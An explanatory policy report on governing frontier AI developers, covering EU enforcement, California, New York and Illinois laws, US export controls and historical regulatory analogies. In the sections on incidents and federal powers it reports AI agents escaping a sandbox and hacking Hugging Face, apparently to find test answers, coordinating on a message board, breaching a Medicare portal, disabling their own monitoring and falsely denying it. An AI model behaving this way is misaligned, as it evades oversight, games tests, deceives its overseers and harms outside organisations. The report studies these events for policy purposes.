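Most leading developers are American, and the Trump administration has treated European fines on American technology companies as an attack on the United States. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. After the fine on X, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. When the Commission announced in July 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under a competition law for digital markets, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reports.

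The Commission is more exposed to such threats than an independent regulator would be, because it also negotiates trade agreements for the EU. In September 2025 it reportedly delayed fining Google over advertising technology after its own trade commissioner objected. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. Central enforcement does have the advantage that it matters less where a company is based. National authorities enforce the EU's privacy law, and some have been slow or short of staff, which could benefit companies based in their countries.

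So far American pressure seems to have delayed some European decisions without stopping them. Fortune (2026) counted billions of euros in EU fines on large technology companies in the week before enforcement of the AI Act began. But those cases were about competition and platforms, where the Commission has long experience and knows what it can defend in court. Its first fine on an AI developer would rest on a new law with disputed limits, so officials may want a very strong case before they risk a trade conflict.

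The EU hopes Washington will become more cooperative. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Uuk describes a renewed European push for global rules since then, and Virkkunen said the EU was raising the subject in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. But Trump, who made the threats over European fines, remains President until January 2029.

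## American state laws and federal powers over AI models

Unlike the European Union, which has the AI Act, the United States has no federal AI safety statute. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that mostly require large AI developers to publish documents and report serious incidents. Even without such a statute, the federal government used export controls in June 2026 to take two of Anthropic's models off the market.

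### Three similar laws

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. OpenAI and other technology companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened the experts whose advice led to a narrower bill, SB 53 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that one version still required audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July.

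The three laws cover the same companies. They define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

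| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Own whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
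| Largest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. About every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It must not make materially false statements about any of this, but it may black out trade secrets and security details.

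None of the laws sets a minimum standard for the framework. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lets a developer change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore still have dropped its promise to pause training, but a developer can no longer legally keep a promise on its website and ignore it.

California and Illinois prohibit developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and require large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. In California, if an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But these protections cover only employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees who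 discover a problem have to rely on their state's general whistleblower laws, as do all employees in New York.

New York's law is the most adaptable because it creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations, including new reporting requirements, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must pay the scheme's running costs, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Illinois also makes developers pay to run its scheme. A compulsory fee gives an overseer steadier funding than British newspapers gave their own overseer, because developers can't stop paying in protest.

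### Trust but verify

Supporters call this approach "trust but verify", a phrase that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) used for the principles behind it. Singer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that if legislators write detailed rules now, they may entrench bad ones, but if they wait for better evidence, people may get hurt. So the state trusts developers, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies then check what the developers say, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules.

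There are good arguments for starting this way. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The 2004 banking rules show that officials can write precise requirements that miss the actual danger.

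But California has so far trusted developers much more than it has checked on them. SB 53 gives no official the right to inspect a developer's computers, test a model or demand internal records. The state gets documents that the developer wrote, plus whatever employees choose to report, which is less access than the SEC had to Bear Stearns. Only the attorney general can sue over a breach.

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an outside auditor to assess every year whether a large developer has complied with its own framework and the rest of the law's safety section. The auditor must have access to experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor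 to read them on the premises and take no notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

These terms are better than the ones PwC had at Facebook, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that has worked poorly in finance and in Gujarat. The law also entitles state officials only to the redacted report, so they may not see the most important passages.

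California is preparing for AI audits but does not require them. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two measures from 2026, one to develop standards for outside evaluators and one to create a register of AI auditors. Only those on the register would be allowed to sell AI audits. That could eventually give Illinois's auditors the public supervision that Arthur Andersen lacked.

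Few people have the skills for this work, and they move between the companies and their overseers. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its authors has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Cultural capture would be easy in so small a field, though these moves don't show that any capture has occurred.

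### The first alleged breach

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, because the framework required extra safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI did not appear to have applied them.

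OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It had no definitive test of this ability and relied on substitutes. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

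OpenAI may have meant what it says it meant, but it settled the ambiguity in its own favour when it wanted to release the product. SB 53 also doesn't penalise developers for making vague promises, which gives them a reason to avoid clear ones that they could be penalised for breaking. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

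The penalty would hardly matter to OpenAI. The maximum of $1 million per violation is about 40 minutes of the company's reported 2025 revenue, and the $3 million maximum for repeat violations in New York and Illinois is about two hours' worth. A court could count several violations, but even a hundred at California's maximum would cost OpenAI only about a quarter of the largest fine it could face for breaching the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry the company more.

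### Incidents that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It turned off the filters that normally stop them from hacking and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers. The models, working as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, found a previously unknown flaw in the only service connecting the sandbox to the outside. They moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently because it might have the answers to their test.

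Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without OpenAI's help, and announced the breach on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible.

California was the only one of the three states whose law was already in force, and it did not receive a mandatory report. At a hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

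1. Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count during a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

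The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the fourth kind could apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking inside a sandbox, and the design did not include an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the law's text better. But they also doubt that the attack met the other conditions, particularly the one about catastrophic risk.

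They also make a more basic objection. Officials need the details of an incident to judge whether a model deceived anyone or has become more dangerous, but SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident only if one of these is true. The developer makes that judgement first, and it has an incentive to conclude that neither is true.

New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition of a critical incident, so a shorter, 72-hour deadline would not have applied to the attack either. New York's new office could use its rulemaking power to ask developers to report more.

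Outsiders learned a good deal about the attack because OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess whether the company's safeguards and response were adequate, which a regulator would have wanted to know.

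By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The company deserves some credit for disclosing them, since other developers may have had similar incidents and kept quiet, but it chose what to publish and when.

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. The delay shows what can happen when disclosure depends on the company. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

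No reporting law seems to have covered the gap. SB 53 would have required a report only if the breach had caused injury or met the test for deception, and the report would have gone to California officials. Australia's own data-breach law requires an organisation to give notice when somebody gets into the personal information it holds, but an organisation cannot report a breach it has not noticed. The developer of the intruding model has no equivalent duty to warn the organisation.

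A case that OpenAI described on 20 October comes closer to California's definition. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in two recent incidents agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. The case involved deception and weakened monitoring, apparently during ordinary work rather than a test, but whether it also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk is debatable. If OpenAI reported it to California, the public would not know, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The state's first anonymised summary is due in 2027.

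The main purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence, so uncertainty about whether anyone is complying with the law is a serious problem. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the request came in the last days of the legislative session, eighteen days after Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure. In November, Singer and colleagues listed fuller incident reporting among the things California still needed to achieve.

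### Federal access before release

The federal government has concentrated on models before they go on sale. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Early access could be useful because officials know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a company's testers do not. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, and a president cannot create a general licence for AI models by executive order alone, because an order needs authority from a statute or the Constitution.

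A review before release also comes too late to prevent an escape during testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and one of the models behind them was not yet on sale.

That same month, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the combination amounts to licensing in practice.

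### How an export law can stop a model

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The department can impose some of these requirements on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule or asking for public comment.

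Such a requirement formally applies only to foreigners, but a company without the necessary licences may find it safest to switch the model off for everybody. A company that sells a model over the internet has customers in many countries and often cannot tell who is using an account, and its own staff may include foreign citizens. Knowingly breaking the rules is a crime that can carry up to 20 years in prison, so executives are unlikely to treat the penalty as a business expense.

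The Act allows controls for national security and foreign policy reasons, and national security is the obvious ground for restricting a powerful model. Arnold and Llerena cite the "regulatory response to Mythos", an Anthropic model, as a sign that the federal government will take the lead when such concerns arise. A test in April showed that the risk can be real. An early version of Mythos broke out of an isolated system when a researcher challenged it to, and then found a way to the wider internet on its own.

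A developer might have a legal argument against this use of export law. When a foreign customer uses a model on an American server, its weights stay in the United States, and the department has previously distinguished between using software remotely and exporting it. But Congress exempted export decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court. The developer would have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and the developer's model might stay offline while judges considered the case.

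The episode shows that a government can stop a leading American developer from selling its best models, and can do so much faster than the EU has ever acted against a large platform. Anthropic's wealth did not prevent this. The company was also about five months from selling its shares to the public and had strong commercial reasons to keep its best products available.

It is much harder to judge how well the power protects the public. In the enforcement pyramid, a company knows which conduct brings the next penalty and what it must do to escape it. Here the government went from voluntary cooperation to a complete withdrawal without publishing a test that a model must pass. Export law also keeps most information about licences confidential. In November The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not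 disclose how the voluntary framework worked either.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of what a model can do might help an attacker. But without criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the nineteen days made Anthropic's models safer. They also could not easily tell whether officials had used the same power to punish a company that criticised the government or to help a better-connected rival. A developer that fears such misuse may cooperate with requests unrelated to safety. Officials could reduce the danger by publishing which kinds of capability trigger a restriction, giving the company written reasons, and letting a judge with security clearance review them quickly.

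### The attempts to override state laws

While federal officials were developing these powers, the White House and some members of Congress were trying to limit those of the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order could not repeal those laws, because only Congress, or an agency acting under a federal statute, can override a valid state law.

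Lawsuits can still weaken a state's position. xAI sued Colorado over its law on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that in April 2026 a magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the law until the court ruled on xAI's request to block it, and that in May the governor signed a much narrower version. The lawsuit may not have been the main reason for the change, since a state working group had proposed the new wording in March.

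Differences between the state frontier laws are not yet a serious problem for developers, though the usual argument for overriding state laws is that developers cannot follow fifty different sets of rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considers the California, New York and Illinois laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice. This seems more accurate than Wiley's description of New York's law as another unique state standard, which is based mainly on the law's 72-hour deadline. A developer can meet that deadline everywhere, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* found that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

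A federal law would have advantages. Congress can fund national laboratories to test models and share secret information with the testers. A state emergency office may have nobody who can interpret a report about a model's hacking abilities. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two California members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, say they do not regret opposing it. Khanna argues that AI should be regulated federally. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, agreed that Congress should act but said many in Washington were "captive to special interests", the Springfield Business Journal reported.

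California and Illinois can already avoid duplication by letting developers meet state incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include equivalent audits. A federal law that simply cancelled the state laws could leave the public with less protection than it has now.

OpenAI now favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that Congress later turns into a national standard. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the state's House unanimously, according to the Daily Herald. But Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, pointed out in the *Guardian* that less than a year earlier some of the companies asking for regulation had been pushing to overturn most state AI laws. They may have sincerely changed their minds after AI agents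 escaped over the summer, though supporting a law with a $1 million fine is also cheaper than fighting it.

In October *Politico* published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates objected that the draft was weaker than the leading bill already before Congress, that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

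Giving a court a role has merit, particularly after what happened to Anthropic in June, because officials would have to show their evidence to somebody independent. The word "imminent" is a problem, however, because officials could rarely prove an imminent catastrophe in time. A model that could help build a weapon might be on sale for months before anyone tried to use it that way, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. A lower standard of proof for a short suspension, and a higher one for a permanent ban, would protect both sides better. Using unlicensed evaluators would also repeat the weakness of company auditing before the PCAOB.

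### Lawsuits by state attorneys general

State attorneys general can act against AI developers without waiting for Congress or an AI law, because every state already has a law against deceptive business practices. New Mexico used its law against Meta, and these laws cover chatbots as they do other products.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. No court has yet decided whether the allegations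 are true.

These lawsuits could cost OpenAI far more than a breach of SB 53. The Florida Attorney General is suing under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, which allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted violations by the number of users, as the New Mexico jury did, the penalties could total billions of dollars. A lawsuit also lets the state demand internal documents and question executives under oath, which SB 53 does not.

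The attorneys general have also asked about the attack on Hugging Face. In August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its isolated testing environment was really isolated. The coalition includes 15 states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened a separate investigation. So states are using general powers to seek information that the new reporting laws did not require.

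Suing companies for deception works better against some dangers than others. Parents can describe what a chatbot told their child, and lawyers can compare it with what the company advertised. But if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, a lawsuit would come too late, because there would be no victims to sue for until the weapon was used. Laws against deception also punish a company for what it claimed, so a cautious developer can protect itself by promising less. The cases are slow, too. New Mexico's verdict came eight years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and at that pace a verdict on a 2026 chatbot would come in 2034, when the chatbot will be long obsolete.

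## What the cases share and whether their lessons apply to AI developers

The lawsuits, state laws and export controls now aimed at AI developers are too new to know how well they will hold up, but the older cases have longer records. The table compares all nine cases on the same five questions. Three of the cases contain two quite different constraints, so each of those has two rows.

| Case | What must the company do? | Who can see whether it does? | What happens if it does not? | Can it leave or rewrite the rule? | How long did it last? |
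|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Charge reasonable rates; let rivals connect | The FCC, mostly through AT&T's own figures | Little, until a lawsuit broke it up | Could not leave, but outlined the 1956 settlement | Right to connect other phones: since 1968. Break-up: about two decades |
| Film studios | Get a seal for every film | An office that read each script | Loss of the best cinemas | Only by giving up those cinemas | About 20 years |
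| British newspapers | Follow an editors' code | Complaints bodies that rarely investigate | Criticism, but so far no fine | Free to leave | Since 1991, weakly |
| Facebook | Keep its privacy promises; run a privacy programme | An assessor it pays, and the FTC | $5 billion penalty, seven years after the order | Cannot leave; disputes the FTC's power to tighten the order | Since 2012, with alleged breaches from the first year |
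| Banks | Hold enough capital for their risks | At first mainly the banks; since 2009 supervisors too | Limits on dividends | Could leave the SEC's programme, but not the later rules | Strict after 2009, looser since 2018 |
| Company auditors | Gather enough evidence before approving accounts | Public inspectors | Penalties from the PCAOB | Only by giving up public companies as clients | Since 2002, with budget cuts in 2026 |
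| Do Not Track | Stop tracking users who object | Almost nobody | Nothing | Free to ignore it | Never took hold |
| Web certificates | Check who controls a site before certifying it | Anyone, through public logs | Browsers reject its certificates | Only by leaving the business | Since about 2011 |
| AI safety pledges | Test models; follow its own safety framework | Mostly the developer | Bad publicity | Yes, and leading developers have loosened theirs | Since 2023 |
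| EU AI Act | Reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | The AI Office, which can demand access | Fines of up to 3% of revenue, or a recall | Only by leaving the EU market | Enforcement since August 2026 |
| US state AI laws | Publish and follow a framework; report some incidents | Mostly the developer and its staff | Up to $1 million for a first violation | Can rewrite its own framework | Since January 2026 |
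| US export controls | Withhold a model from foreigners without a licence | Federal officials | Criminal penalties | No | 19 days in 2026 |

### What went with lasting restraint

For years, the film studios before 1948, the banks after 2009 and the web's certificate authorities all did expensive things they would not have chosen to do. In each case, somebody outside the company could see the facts and had a penalty they could realistically use, and the company could not easily leave. Elsewhere, constraints often failed because the company paid the people who checked on it, or because politicians lost interest once a crisis had passed. Together these suggest five conditions for effective restraint, but they are a rough guide at best, and each has a case that does not fit.

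Overseers that could check the facts themselves have usually done better than those that relied on the company. Google found improper certificates in public logs within minutes, whereas the Press Complaints Commission wrote to the newspaper it suspected and believed the reply. In one exception, SEC staff could see that Bear Stearns held too many mortgage securities but let it carry on. The AT&T break-up is a different kind of exception, because it opened the market without anyone having to work out the company's costs.

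Penalties worked when the enforcer could use them without hurting too many other people. Browser makers rejected DigiNotar within days, but took about a year and a half to reject Symantec because so many websites depended on it. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 do not fit this pattern, since both companies held back work without the threat of a penalty and decided for themselves when to resume.

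Whether a scheme is formally voluntary matters less than what a company loses by leaving it. Hollywood's code was voluntary, but no large studio wanted to lose access to the best cinemas. Northern & Shell lost almost nothing when it left the newspapers' scheme. Facebook doesn't fit this pattern, because it could not leave the FTC's order but, according to the FTC, broke it within months.

Auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly when factories no longer chose or paid them. The studios paid for Joseph Breen's office, but it was still strict, and fear of a boycott gave them a reason to want it that way. Companies also fund the public inspectors of company auditors, but through compulsory fees. The risk of lenient inspection seems to come from letting a company choose its inspector or stop paying one it dislikes.

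Public anger produces rules quickly and then fades, so rules may last longer when they give someone a private interest in defending them. Congress relaxed the bank rules ten years after the financial crisis, and in 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB. But the right to plug any approved telephone into the network has survived since 1968, probably because manufacturers and customers soon stood to lose if it was repealed. Browser makers enforce the certificate rules for their own reasons, so enforcement doesn't depend on who wins elections.

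### How much nine cases can prove

These cases are not a random sample. The conditions also came from studying the cases, so the cases cannot independently test them. Five conditions, each present or absent, make 32 possible combinations, and nine cases cannot cover them all. The certificate rules, for instance, combined public evidence with a severe penalty and no easy exit, so their success does not show which of these mattered most. The three attempts to govern AI developers are also too recent to provide evidence about lasting restraint, which leaves six cases for that question.

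Failures are easier to study than successes. The collapse of Bear Stearns led to an inspector general's audit, the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank to a Federal Reserve review, and phone hacking to a long public inquiry. When a supervisor quietly talks a bank out of a risky plan, there is usually nothing to publish. Well-documented cases therefore tend to make regulators look worse than they are. Failures that nobody notices also go unexamined, which biases the record the other way. For more than four years, for example, the hacking at the *News of the World* looked like the work of one reporter and one investigator.

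The best evidence comes from comparisons within the cases. Comparing German banks that lent to the same borrower supports the point about self-measurement, and comparing two ways of paying auditors in Gujarat supports the point about who pays the verifier. The evidence on political backing is weaker because it comes from a few histories that could have gone differently.

### What may be different about AI

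A telephone network or a bank has a fairly clear job, and a regulator can ask how well it does that job. General-purpose AI models have no single purpose. In 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), AI policy experts named 14 different goals for regulating these models. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal in more than seven.

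The technology also changes faster than the rules. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers adjust their models' weights almost weekly, so a safety test may describe a model that has already changed. He puts the improvement in the efficiency of AI methods at around 400 per cent a year. Even if that means only a fourfold gain, a capability that takes 10^26 computing operations to train, the threshold in the American state laws, would take about 6 × 10^24 two years later. That is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25.

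A fixed threshold can also catch too many companies. As computing gets cheaper, small firms will be able to train models that exceed it, even if those models are far behind the leaders'. Ball would therefore regulate the company rather than the model. The state laws already do this in part, through their revenue test. The European Commission can also add models below its threshold to those it regulates, if it notices in time that they are dangerous.

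Governments want AI for their own security, as the Defense Department wanted an intact AT&T. A government that hopes to gain a military advantage from a model has a reason to be lenient with its developer. But security concerns can also make a government stricter, and they probably led to the export controls on Anthropic's models.

A more serious difference is that regulators have usually learned from disasters, and the regulation of American steamboats shows how slow this can be. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, within three months of an explosion near Cincinnati that killed about 150 people. The law required inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe, but didn't specify how. Congress added detailed standards in 1852 after another disaster, and created a national inspection service with real authority only in 1871, six years after the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded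 and killed well over a thousand people.

Enron, the 2008 crisis and DigiNotar each led to reform after the harm was done. But if a model helped someone start a pandemic, the first disaster might be so large that better rules afterwards would be little comfort. Nobody knows how likely this is. The older cases offer little guidance on how to get the rules right before a disaster of this kind.

### Four other technologies

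*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these cases partly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments and scientists had handled them.

Nuclear weapons spread much less than many people had feared. President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, and South Africa later dismantled its arsenal. Vermeer notes that efforts to stop the spread concentrated on things inspectors could track, such as nuclear material, weapons tests and missiles. An AI model is a set of files, which a thief could copy without anything going missing.

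The American government's export controls on encryption are the cautionary example. The controls failed to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad because people could share the software and the ideas behind it. The weaker versions companies made for export also left security flaws, some of which researchers were still finding in 2023.

In the 1970s biologists worried that combining DNA from different organisms might create dangerous microbes, and agreed to pause some experiments. Laboratories everywhere kept to the pause. In 1975 about 140 people, including scientists, lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for resuming the work. Being a small community with mostly technical questions to settle helped them agree. Agreement was harder on editing human embryos, which raised ethical questions and involved more people and more money. In 2018 a Chinese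 scientist announced the first gene-edited babies. He had broken his country's rules, and other researchers had known about the work without stopping it.

The internet's engineers largely governed themselves through open technical standards. But its early developers did not think the technology might kill people, so Vermeer considers the internet a useful model only for AI that poses little risk.

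He concludes that "AI is like all these examples, and none of them", and explains when each comparison would fit. If dangerous AI still needs huge resources and specialised chips, something like nuclear inspection could work. If people can eventually build it on ordinary computers, controls on hardware may fail. He thinks agreement among researchers, as in genetic engineering, would then be a better hope than the approach governments took to encryption. The export controls of June 2026 worked because Anthropic's models ran on computers the company controlled and were not files that anyone could download.

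### What AI developers have in common with older companies

For now, the largest developers look more like nuclear programmes than like people sharing encryption software, because they need enormous numbers of specialised chips from a few suppliers. Ball argues against a single central regulator, but he accepts that the legal system can keep track of the leading firms' work fairly easily without a huge new agency, because there are so few of them.

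These firms also depend on other people's money. Anthropic's computing commitments tie it to suppliers and investors. As a listed company, it must publish audited accounts, and shareholders can sue it if it misleads them. Ball expects developers to rely heavily on their reputations when they sell to businesses in regulated industries, such as banking.

Earlier industries also seemed too fast-moving and technical for outsiders to follow. Regulators never knew as much as AT&T's engineers or the banks' modellers. They did better when they used rules that required less of this knowledge, such as the registration of telephones and the leverage ratio for banks.

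Acting early also carries risks, because rules can outlast the technology they were written for. In 1865 the British Parliament limited steam vehicles on the roads to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required a person to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament had in mind traction engines that weighed twelve tons or more, but strict limits still applied to much lighter motor cars until 1896. This example supports letting officials revise technical rules, as New York's new office can, more strongly than it supports having no rules.

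Lessons about incentives probably transfer best to AI developers. An auditor who wants to keep a client will be tempted to go easy on it, whether the client makes textiles or AI models. Specific rules transfer less well. Bank capital ratios, for example, have no obvious equivalent for a model that can write both poems and computer viruses.

### How AI companies influence the rules

The companies that need restraining also help decide the restraints. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes rapidly, the industry knows more than its regulator, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions are true of AI, so capture is a serious risk, though this does not show that it has happened.

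In 17 interviews in January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues asked people from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups which methods AI companies were using to influence American policy. None of the interviewees then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews, lobbying and other advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military on its own statistics.

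Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, which is closer to Stigler's main worry. Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured American policy.

These are informed opinions, but they come from a small group recruited partly through referrals. They cannot show how often companies used each method or whether it changed a law. One expert worried that the companies' voluntary safety promises were setting the agenda for regulation. That worry looks better founded now that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws built around frameworks that developers write for themselves. But legislators might have taken this approach without any pressure, because they had little else to build on.

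Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are much more alarmed. They identified 27 "capture mechanisms" and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. But the result depends heavily on which articles they read. They took 25 from their own collection on regulation and capture, and 75 from Reuters' coverage of AI policy around three international summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group and only 3 per cent of the second.

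The labels were also hard to apply. Two researchers read each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they chose no mechanism in common, though they agreed on a final list after discussing their differences. Some of the mechanisms are far from capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. They include exaggerating what a product can do and disregarding existing law, which may show that enforcement is weak but not that a company controls the regulator.

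Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show any effect on regulation, yet they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their study is more useful as a catalogue of tactics and arguments. The most common was the argument that regulation stifles innovation.

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Google spent about $6.5 million, much as in earlier years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any big technology company. These amounts are tiny for such companies, and Anthropic's half-year spending was about 0.003 per cent of what it raised around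 its stock-market listing.

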